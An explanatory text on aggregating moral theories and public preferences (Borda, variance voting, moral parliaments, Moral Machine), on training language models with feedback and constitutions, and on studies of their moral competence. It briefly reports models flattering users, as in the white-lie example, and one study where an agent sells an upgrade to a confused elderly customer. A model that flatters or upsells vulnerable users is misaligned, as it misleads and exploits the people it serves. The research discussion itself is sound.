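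Some theories may only rank options, with no meaningful measure of how much better one is than another. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger. They defend the Borda rule for such theories. Under this rule, an option earns points for each option a theory ranks below it, weighted by credence in that theory.

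When the gaps between a theory's scores are meaningful but not comparable across theories, variance normalisation gives every theory the same spread. The designer subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. The utilitarian scores become +1 for x and −1 for y, and the rights scores become −1 for x and +1 for y. Weighted by credence, x gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and y gets −0.2, so x wins. Dividing the rights scores by 50 no longer changes the result, because it also divides their standard deviation by 50.

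But x is chosen here only because there are two options. Any theory that isn't indifferent between two options ends up with scores of +1 and −1, however much is at stake, so the more probable theory always determines the choice.

Measuring the spread over many decisions avoids this. Suppose the hospital just as often faces a decision about visiting hours, where the utilitarian theory favours one option by 6 points and the rights theory favours the other by 5. Averaged over both decisions, the standard deviations are about 2.2 and 19.5. In the decision about records, x now gets about −0.3 and y gets 0.3. The rights theory prevails because this decision is unusually important by that theory's standards. The method still assumes that equally much is at stake overall under each theory. Someone who thinks that far more in life is morally important under one theory than under the other would reject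 this assumption.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different solution in 2009, a moral parliament. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. If a simple majority decided everything, utilitarians with 60 of the 100 seats would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote.

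The utilitarian delegates could then concede the records decision to the rights delegates in return for the decision on visiting hours. The utilitarians give up a 60 per cent chance of 2 points, worth 1.2 expected points, for an extra 40 per cent chance of 6 points, worth 2.4. The rights delegates give up 2 expected points and gain 33. Both sides benefit without anyone comparing one theory's points with the other's. A programmer would still have to specify how the delegates bargain, and different procedures could lead to different deals.

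### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built two methods of this kind into programs that learn by trial and error. These programs, or agents, moved around small grids containing versions of the trolley problem. A utilitarian theory counted all harms, while a deontological theory counted only harms that the agent caused.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program votes on behalf of each theory. Each program has a limited budget of votes, which the system weights by credence, and votes strategically to get the best results by its theory's standards. In variance voting, which involves no strategy, the system calculates each theory's scores for the available actions, including their later consequences, and normalises them by their average variance over the situations the agent encounters.

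| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Put more people in the trolley's path | In a single decision, the number makes no difference | The agent becomes more willing to divert the trolley |
| Offer a compromise | The agent almost never takes it | The agent takes it when the credences are similar |
| Add a disastrous option that neither theory favours | The choice stays the same | The choice often changes |

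The agent could do nothing, push a large man into the trolley's path, or divert the trolley towards two people. Pushing the man was the best option under the utilitarian theory and the worst under the deontological one, and diverting the trolley was the compromise. With six people in danger and equal credences, variance normalisation applied to this one decision scores diverting the trolley at 0.43, doing nothing at −0.20 and pushing the man at −0.22. Under Nash voting, the program with slightly more credence behind it can spend its whole budget on its favourite action and win outright.

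The disastrous option was a "doomsday" button that harmed a huge number of people. Suppose five people are in danger, one stands on the side track, and the utilitarian theory has a credence of 0.6. If the agent can only divert the trolley or do nothing, variance normalisation favours diverting it. Adding the button widens the range of utilitarian values so much that, after normalisation, the difference between one death and five almost vanishes, and the agent does nothing. Removing the button from the list of options would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that fix to more complicated ones.

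These are toy problems, and somebody had already converted each theory into a short list of numbers. The experiments are good evidence of how the voting methods behave, but not of whether they would work in a hospital. Ecoffet and Lehman also assume fixed credences, which they say might come from the designer or from a survey of the people affected. A survey seems a poor source, because if 60 per cent of people are utilitarians, it doesn't follow that utilitarianism has a 60 per cent chance of being true.

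### When majorities go round in circles

A survey is more relevant when the aim is to give people a say, but even a simple vote can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three doctors rank three rules for allocating kidneys:

| Doctor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sickest first | Most years gained | Longest wait |
| 2 | Most years gained | Longest wait | Sickest first |
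| 3 | Longest wait | Sickest first | Most years gained |

Doctors 1 and 3 prefer "sickest first" to "most years gained". Doctors 1 and 2 prefer "most years gained" to "longest wait". Doctors 2 and 3 prefer "longest wait" to "sickest first". Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two of the three doctors would prefer the same alternative.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting method fully escapes such trouble. If there are at least two voters and three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also satisfy these conditions:

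- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.
- **No dictator:** there is no one person whose preferences the group always follows.

The Borda rule avoids cycles by giving up independence. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v become unavailable, y beats x by 3 points to 2, though nobody has changed their mind about x or y. The doomsday button caused the same kind of reversal among theories.

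Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. A program could avoid it by adding up how strongly people prefer each option, but it would then need to compare one person's points with another's, which is much like comparing points between theories.

### A model for every voter

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a self-driving car to be able to consult over a million people in a split second. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. For each visitor, they estimated a list of weights, β, on 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group or whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The probability that the visitor prefers outcome a to outcome b is:

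P(a over b) = Φ(β · (a − b))

The dot means that the program multiplies each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adds the results. The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, converts the total into a probability. The researchers then averaged all the weights into one list. In an emergency, the car would score each available outcome with that list and choose the one with the highest score.

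Suppose one voter gives each child 3 points and each adult 1, while another gives everyone 1. The average is 2 points per child and 1 per adult, so the car would save two children over three adults, by 4 points to 3, even though the second voter would have saved the adults.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for a model like their averaged one, the highest-scoring outcome is a winner under most common voting rules. The result avoids the trouble with voting only because averaging has already combined the voters' weights into a single list. That list gives each outcome one score, so it cannot produce a cycle even if the original voters would.

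The averaged model made the same choice as a Borda vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of tests with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. This is evidence that the average represents the individual models well, but it does not show that those models represent the voters or that the choices are morally right. Each visitor had made only about 14 choices. In simulations with 20 voters, models trained on 30 choices each picked the correct group winner 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for models trained on 100.

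### What averaging does to a minority

A method can represent the whole population accurately and still be unfair to part of it. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a simplified population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. They asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

A minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, even if everyone reports their views honestly. If each group's weights are pictured as an arrow, the shortfall grows with the angle between the two arrows. At 0 degrees the groups agree about everything. Under the model's assumptions, a 30 per cent minority wins about 26 per cent of disputes at 90 degrees, 21 per cent at 120 degrees and 13 per cent at 150 degrees. At 180 degrees, where the groups disagree about everything, it wins none.

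Dishonest reporting makes this worse. A minority can exaggerate its views to pull the average towards itself, but the majority can always cancel the effect by exaggerating in the other direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever this process reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups have almost opposite views and are nearly equal in size, there may be no stable outcome. Casual visitors to a website probably wouldn't bother to exaggerate, but a lobby might if the results determined how cars behave.

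Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would not help, because with two uniform groups the majority would always win. Choosing one person at random and following their weights would give the minority exactly its share of influence on average, and nobody could gain by lying, but it would leave life-and-death policy to chance.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a less drastic alternative, in which each country has a separate model and the models vote over a series of decisions. The voting rules are designed to give groups influence in proportion to their size. In tests on Moral Machine data, a single combined model leaned towards majority opinion. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats countries as voters, but each one approves the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies it scores highest, so a widely acceptable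 policy can do well even if it is nobody's favourite.

Proportional influence is a sensible aim when groups share a budget, because each can have part of what it wants. It is harder to defend when one group wants to deny protection to another. For example, if 30 per cent of people thought that cars should sacrifice women to save men, they would not be entitled to decide what cars do in 30 per cent of accidents.

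### Social choice and AI alignment

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model on people's judgements of its answers. If 60 per cent of the judges prefer a blunt answer and 40 per cent a gentle one, a system that learns one score for each answer will rate the blunt one higher. Training the model to maximise that score could make it blunt with everybody, which may contribute to the narrow range of values in language models' answers.

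Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should treat disagreement in human feedback as a problem of collective decision-making. Developers have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, offers tested ways to think about each of these choices. The case is strong, because even a developer who simply pools the answers has chosen a way to combine them.

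*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, reports conditions under which methods of learning from human feedback provably violate desirable properties of aggregation. Developers can use such proofs to see which properties a method will violate, but the proofs don't establish which violations are acceptable, or whether the people whose feedback developers collect should decide the matter at all.

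### What people could agree to

Contractualists ask which rule everyone affected could reasonably accept, instead of which option gets the most support. Sydney Levine, who led the research on universalisation, applies this idea to AI with her colleagues in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). They propose that AI systems approximate the agreement those affected would likely reach, because real negotiations would be slow and expensive. The systems would use more effort when a better approximation justifies it.

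A hospital robot waiting for a lift could usually follow the rule "first come, first served". If a nurse arrived with a patient who was bleeding heavily, the robot could work out that everyone in the queue would agree to let them go first. For a new policy that affected hundreds of patients, it should probably leave the decision to people who could consult the patients.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares two ways of calculating a compromise. The utilitarian method adds up each group's benefits, while the contractualist method multiplies them. Suppose one plan gives two groups benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 5. The first plan has the higher sum, 10 against 9, but the second has the higher product, 20 against 9. Participants strongly preferred the compromises with the higher product.

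Multiplying the groups' scores together also removes part of the problem of scale. If one group's scores are all made 50 times larger, every product becomes 50 times larger, so the options keep the same ranking. But someone must decide what counts as zero, usually what each group would get without an agreement. A group that would do badly without one then starts from a weak position, which may be unjust. Predicting that people would accept an agreement is also different from getting their consent, and a robot's prediction can be wrong. Infants and animals can't negotiate, so someone has to decide whether and how to represent their interests.

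### Germany's rule on age

In 2017, the German commission banned using age, sex, or physical or mental condition to decide whom a self-driving car should spare. A public vote might have reversed the ban on using age. The commission did accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The German parliament included a similar ban in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which forbids cars from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

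The public's preference for sparing the young isn't obviously a prejudice. Sparing the young can save more years of life, and some philosophers argue that everyone deserves a fair share of life before anyone gets more. A rule that favours the young could also treat people equally over their whole lives, since everyone who grows old was once young. This last argument could not justify a rule that favours women. But people who are already old when a rule favouring the young takes effect would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited, and many people think that age does not weaken a stranger's claim to be rescued.

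But the strength of that preference depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. A regulator should want a more stable finding before using it to decide who should face a higher risk of death.

Experts, the law and the public are suited to different parts of the decision. Engineers know best how reliably a car can estimate someone's age and how likely a manoeuvre is to kill. When several policies are permissible, public preferences deserve a lot of weight, for example on how much slower journeys should be in return for fewer injuries. Legal rights exist partly to protect people whom a majority would be willing to sacrifice, so a survey alone should not override those rights. If the public still favoured saving the young after hearing the arguments, parliament would have a reason to reconsider the law, but this would not justify a carmaker ignoring it.

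Noothigattu and colleagues' design already gives the law priority over the averaged preferences, which the car uses only when technical options and legal constraints don't settle the choice. In Germany, a designer would have to remove age and the other prohibited features before averaging. That might not be enough, since a car that gave weight to height would still treat children differently from adults. A regulator would therefore need to test the car's choices as well as check its list of features.

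## How language models acquire moral norms and how their moral competence is tested

A language model picks up moral norms during training and stores them in billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read as rules. A regulator can read the list of features that a self-driving car takes into account, but nobody writes such a list for a language model, so people mostly have to test the model to find out which norms it has learned.

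Much of a model's moral knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. A model that can predict how "He felt guilty because he had" continues must have learned something about what makes people feel guilty. The training text includes advice columns, court judgments and moral philosophy, but also racist abuse and excuses for fraud. So a pretrained model can write like a moral person or an immoral one, depending on the text it has to continue.

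Developers then use ratings to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney survey, with each score replaced by its logarithm. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The language model acquires norms from the raters' choices, even if no rater states them.

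Some developers also write their norms down. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them. Most of it explains values such as honesty and care for others, but it also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The Model Spec ranks rules and instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Many of the rules are defaults that developers or users may change.

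### From a sentence to a change in the model

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Suppose a user shares a clumsy wedding speech and asks whether it is good. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI, which could turn the sentence about white lies into a change in the model like this:

1. The model drafts an answer, such as "It's wonderful, don't change a word!"
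2. The developer shows the model its draft together with the sentence, and has it criticise and rewrite the draft. The new version praises the opening and points out that the speech barely mentions the bride.
3. The developer trains the model on many rewritten answers, adjusting the weights so that such answers become more likely.
4. For other requests, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the sentence better. These choices train a reward model.
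5. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Steps 2 and 4 can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A model may flatter the user in its first draft and still identify the flattery when the developer asks about it. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, and that developers could use that understanding to improve the behaviour.

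How much the model changes depends on the answers' scores and on how strongly the developer penalises moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the standard method, a number β sets this penalty. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the frank answer over the flattering one by e^((r_frank − r_flattering)/β). Suppose the frank answer wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so that its score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 0.5, the odds rise 16-fold. A model that gave the frank answer 30 per cent of the time would then give it 87 per cent of the time.

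The rule that MedEthEx learned about refused treatment is a line in a program that anyone can find, read and delete, and the program applies it whenever its conditions hold. After training, a language model can apply the constitution's norm about white lies without having the sentence in its prompt, and no particular weight contains the norm. The developer can't delete it without more training, and the model can still give a flattering answer. But nobody had to define "white lie" in yes-or-no variables, and the model may apply the norm to a business plan or a haircut that no training example mentioned. It may also apply the norm too widely or too narrowly, and reading the constitution won't show which.

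Developers can bring a model's behavior closer to written rules by having the model consult them. They can include the rules in its instructions for every conversation, or train it to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before answering, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Either way, a reader may be able to see which rule the model cited, but the citation doesn't prove that the rule determined the answer.

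### Performance and competence

A model that gives frank feedback on a speech might be responding to the user's interest in the truth, or it might have learned that requests for feedback usually come before polite criticism. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, is built around this difference. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine that interviewed co-author and philosopher Joshua May, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

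*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would not be considered good at mathematics, because it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller.

Moral competence matters in practice because developers can test only a tiny fraction of the cases a model will face. A model that gives the right answers for the right reasons is more likely to give right answers in untested cases. Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in determining whether a model has the right reasons for its answers.

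The first problem is imitation, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and decades of commentary, so a good answer may just repeat someone else's. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases that mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns. One of their examples involves artificial insemination that makes a father his child's half-brother, as would happen if his own father donated the sperm. A model that reacted to surface features might condemn this as incest, though nobody involved has had sex with a relative.

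Moral competence is also hard to test because many considerations bear on a case, and their importance depends on context. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding her surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test therefore changes relevant and irrelevant details separately and checks that only the relevant ones affect the answer. Researchers have also found that some models give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended. A case with ten yes-or-no details has 1,024 versions, and changing the wording or format adds more.

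The last difficulty is moral pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so a test needs some standard other than one correct verdict per case. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Snoswell and colleagues would replace the correct verdict with four signs of a reasonable agent: its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This second approach seems right for disputed cases, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and people disagree about that too.

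May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. His claim that nobody has shown current systems to be competent is easier to defend, because poor tests can't establish whether they are.

### The value problem and the norm problem

Kierans and colleagues divide the tests differently, into those for the value problem (predicting a population's judgements) and those for the norm problem (validly deriving a judgement from a moral theory).

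Their main example of why success at one doesn't show success at the other is care/harm, one of the moral foundations. Psychologists measure how much someone cares about harm with questionnaires. But people who care equally about harm can disagree about what to do. Suppose researchers could secretly infect 20 prisoners to develop a vaccine that would save 1,000 lives:

- A utilitarian adds up the harms. If there are no other effects, the experiment is right.
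- A Kantian forbids it whatever the total, because it uses the prisoners merely as means.
- A virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do, and probably refuses.

All three could get the maximum score for care. That score shows that a model treats harm as important, but not that it can apply any of these principles. The fairness category has the same problem, since people who want equal pay and people who want pay in proportion to work are both concerned about fairness.

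Researchers often test a model's moral verdicts without testing its reasoning. Kierans and colleagues criticise the *LLM Ethics Benchmark* for defining moral reasoning as applying principles to reach justified conclusions but scoring models on patterns of moral foundations. None of the nine representative tests they compared combined a shared vocabulary of norms, an evaluation of the model's reasoning and a check on whether the model found the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. Researchers compared verdicts with a reference answer in 52, asked for justifications in 33 and assessed the quality of the reasoning in 27. None investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict.

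Because the norm problem tests derivations, using it as a standard would probably favour the theories that are easiest to write down, as the early ethical machines did. What counts as a valid derivation is fairly clear for utilitarianism but much less clear for virtue ethics, and particularists think good moral judgement doesn't consist in deriving verdicts from principles at all.

### Predicting a divided public

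Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the value problem in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Because the forum is probably in the models' training data, the researchers had one model rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never identified as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements. They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the models with the share from people.

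The average gap between a model and the public ranged from 23 to 34 percentage points. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew as opinion became more divided. On the most divisive dilemmas, it reached about 34 points for the GPT models, because models usually kept giving the same verdict, most often "acceptable".

The models' reasons were also less varied. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Russo and colleagues reduced both differences by giving the model, before each answer, a random selection of the values people raise on the topic. This brought the average gap down to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best of their other methods.

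Whether the gap is a fault depends on what the model is for. If 55 per cent of people find an act acceptable and a model always calls it acceptable, the gap is 45 points, even though the model matches the majority. To close the gap, the model would have to call the act unacceptable in 45 per cent of conversations. That would suit a researcher simulating public opinion, but it would be a strange way to advise people, because two users with the same problem could get opposite answers by chance. A model giving advice could instead explain to each user why people disagree. The narrow range of reasons is the more worrying finding, since a user might never hear a consideration that many people would have raised.

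### Finding the relevant features

Kilov and colleagues tested competence more directly by dividing moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall judgement, and saying what further information would help. Six models and lay people completed these tasks for 12 published cases. For each case, the researchers picked the best of several human answers. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without seeing any reference answer.

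The models' answers did as well as the human answers or better on all five tasks. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons, with the human answers set at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

But published cases are easier to answer because the writer has already left out irrelevant details and used morally loaded words such as "steal" or "betray". For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. This time no model beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 −0.14, which means people would prefer their answers to the lay people's 41, 45 and 47 per cent of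 the time, respectively. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. There were no significant differences between the models and the lay people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

These differences are modest and could have causes other than irrelevant detail. The second set of cases was also new, so the models could not have read them in training. The human answers came from different people, and if those answers were better, every model would look worse. The study also included moral philosophers, but the raters did not prefer their answers to those of lay people. Either training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases or lay raters can't recognise when it does, and the second possibility would make all the scores less reliable.

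*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tests models without human raters. Its test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases written by a language model. Eight newer models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first on its own and then with added noise: an emotional story about something else, irrelevant details, or an unrelated earlier conversation. A model's list should stay the same if the noise doesn't change which features are morally relevant.

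Kilov and colleagues used a separate model to turn the features listed for the clean and noisy versions of a case into lists of numbers, then measured how similar those lists were. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Clean and noisy versions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for two unrelated cases. A far smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, sometimes scored no higher on noisy versions than the larger models did on unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers think it mostly changed how finely the model divided up the same content.

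That may be right, but scoring above unrelated cases is a weak test. Suppose a model lists five features of a clean case. When noise is added, it lists close equivalents of four, each with a similarity of 0.9, and misses the fifth, whose nearest match scores 0.5. The average is 0.82, well within the reported range, even if the missing feature should have decided the case. The researchers also acknowledge that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. Their results are good evidence that noise doesn't derail current models, but weaker evidence that the models find every important feature.

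### MoReBench and the dispute over its scores

Another way to test reasoning is to score it against a list of criteria. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench in 2025, with 1,000 moral dilemmas and a list of criteria for each, written by professional philosophers. A list typically has 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether the answer identifies who is affected. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Strong models satisfied only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria.

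In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores make models look worse than they are. A good answer to a dilemma doesn't list every consideration, so leaving one out doesn't show that a model is unaware of it. They instead asked models to write the marking criteria, as the philosophers had done.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's criteria | Score for the model's ordinary answer |
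|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. Across 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's criteria and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Many of the models' extra points were about good reasoning in general, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some may not count as moral considerations.

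They also found problems with the criteria. Chiu and colleagues had told the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 classified 44 per cent of the criteria as breaking this rule, often because they combined several demands. GPT-5.4 rewrote them and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the results. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar are right that the original scores don't show models to be bad at moral reasoning. Philosophers hadn't taken the same test, so 70 per cent could be above or below an expert's score. But their own results are also hard to interpret. Rewriting criteria to be more general usually makes them easier for anyone to meet. And if Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covers more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, then either almost any language model can identify moral considerations or the measure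 is too lenient to distinguish good work from bad. In the last column, the larger models score over 10 points higher, which suggests that scale helps more with using considerations than with listing them.

Kierans and colleagues see a further flaw in MoReBench. Its designers adjust scores for length so that a model can't score well just by writing more, but this lets a model do well with a terse answer that mentions the right points without showing how it got from them to its conclusion. Zhu and Lazar likewise accept that such criteria can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

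### Ranking moral values

Anyone who weighs moral values against each other should be able to rank them. If breaking a promise is worse than insulting someone, and insulting someone is worse than skipping a queue, then breaking a promise is worse than skipping a queue. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for this property, called transitivity, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

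The researchers used descriptions of acts that violate one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. They gave each model two acts at a time and asked it to choose the worse one. They read the probability of each choice from the model's prediction of its first token, so they didn't have to ask repeatedly. Each model judged six sets of acts, from more to less severe, and then judged them again with the order within each pair reversed, for a total of 60 sets of choices across all models.

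In 36 of the 60, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin flip settled each pair, the choices would fit a single ranking only 0.24 per cent of the time (7! rankings out of 2^21 patterns). Only 8 of the 60 also met a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time for every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2.

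Reversing the order of the acts within each pair disrupted the results most, changing the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, this change alone moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least serious. People also show order effects in moral choices, but no moral theory treats the order of the options as morally relevant.

Averaging can hide such problems. In this invented example, a model makes inconsistent choices on two sets of acts:

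| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm worse than unfairness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| unfairness worse than disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| harm worse than disloyalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In set 1, the model usually judges harm worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than harm, so its judgments form a circle. In set 2, the circle runs the other way. Averaging the sets produces a consistent ranking with harm as the worst violation. Wasson and colleagues found this pattern in real data. After averaging, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual rankings. Earlier claims that models share a stable set of moral priorities may partly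 reflect such averaging.

The models in this study chose without reasoning first, so the results cover only their immediate answers. A model that compared the acts step by step might be more consistent.

### Deciding under different wordings

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models as agents that had to act. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting could let the spill spread. In another, it could sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down. In the third, a financial company's customer asks how the company uses personal data, and the model can answer directly or send a link to the privacy policy, which is the preferred response in its instructions.

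Both options are defensible in each scenario, so the researchers scored consistency instead of correctness. They wrote five versions of every scenario with the same facts in different words, and combined each with five levels of stakes, such as a larger spill. Each model faced each combination 100 times. They measured four properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stability | Rewording the scenario doesn't change the decision |
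| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the model moves in one direction or stays put |
| Decisiveness | The model usually makes the same choice in the same situation |
| Pareto viability | If everyone affected prefers one option and it is permitted, the model takes it |

Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, from almost never under one wording to almost always under another. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. These are each model's largest shifts, but a company that tested only one wording wouldn't know whether its result was typical or extreme.

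The models handled rising stakes much better. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the monotonicity score was at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half the customer's pension. So the models respond to morally relevant facts as well as to wording.

A model can be consistent and still get a case wrong. When the customer asked about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave a direct answer. It still did so after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Training could have made a norm of openness too strong, though Libert and colleagues did not trace the cause.

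They conclude that current agents may not be the kind of thing that anyone can align with a set of values, because their decisions don't express a stable policy. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. The dilemmas were also close ones, and people deciding between kidney patients changed their answers on hard cases too. But someone torn between two options would be expected to waver under every wording. When a model instead chooses one option almost every time under one wording, and the other under a paraphrase, the wording is determining its choice.

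### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in which models they tested, what they had the models do and how they scored the answers.

| Study | Models | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 | Analyse a case in five steps | Lay people compare answers |
| Russo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, three Claude 3 and 3.5 models, Llama 3, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5, DBRX | Judge a personal conflict | Distance from the public's verdicts |
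| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and others | Analyse a dilemma or write marking criteria | A language model applies the criteria |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super, Gemma 4 | List relevant features | Similarity with and without noise |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Llama 4, and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok | Choose the worse of two acts | Fit with a ranking |
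| Libert and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 | Act or hold back | Consistency |

Irrelevant detail seemed to hurt models' performance in 2025 but not in 2026, perhaps because the 2026 models were newer and were set to reason at length before answering. But the scoring also changed, from human preferences to measured similarity, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real. Running the 2026 models through the 2025 experiment would help answer this. Even the newest models in the table date from the first half of 2026, and their makers have released others since.

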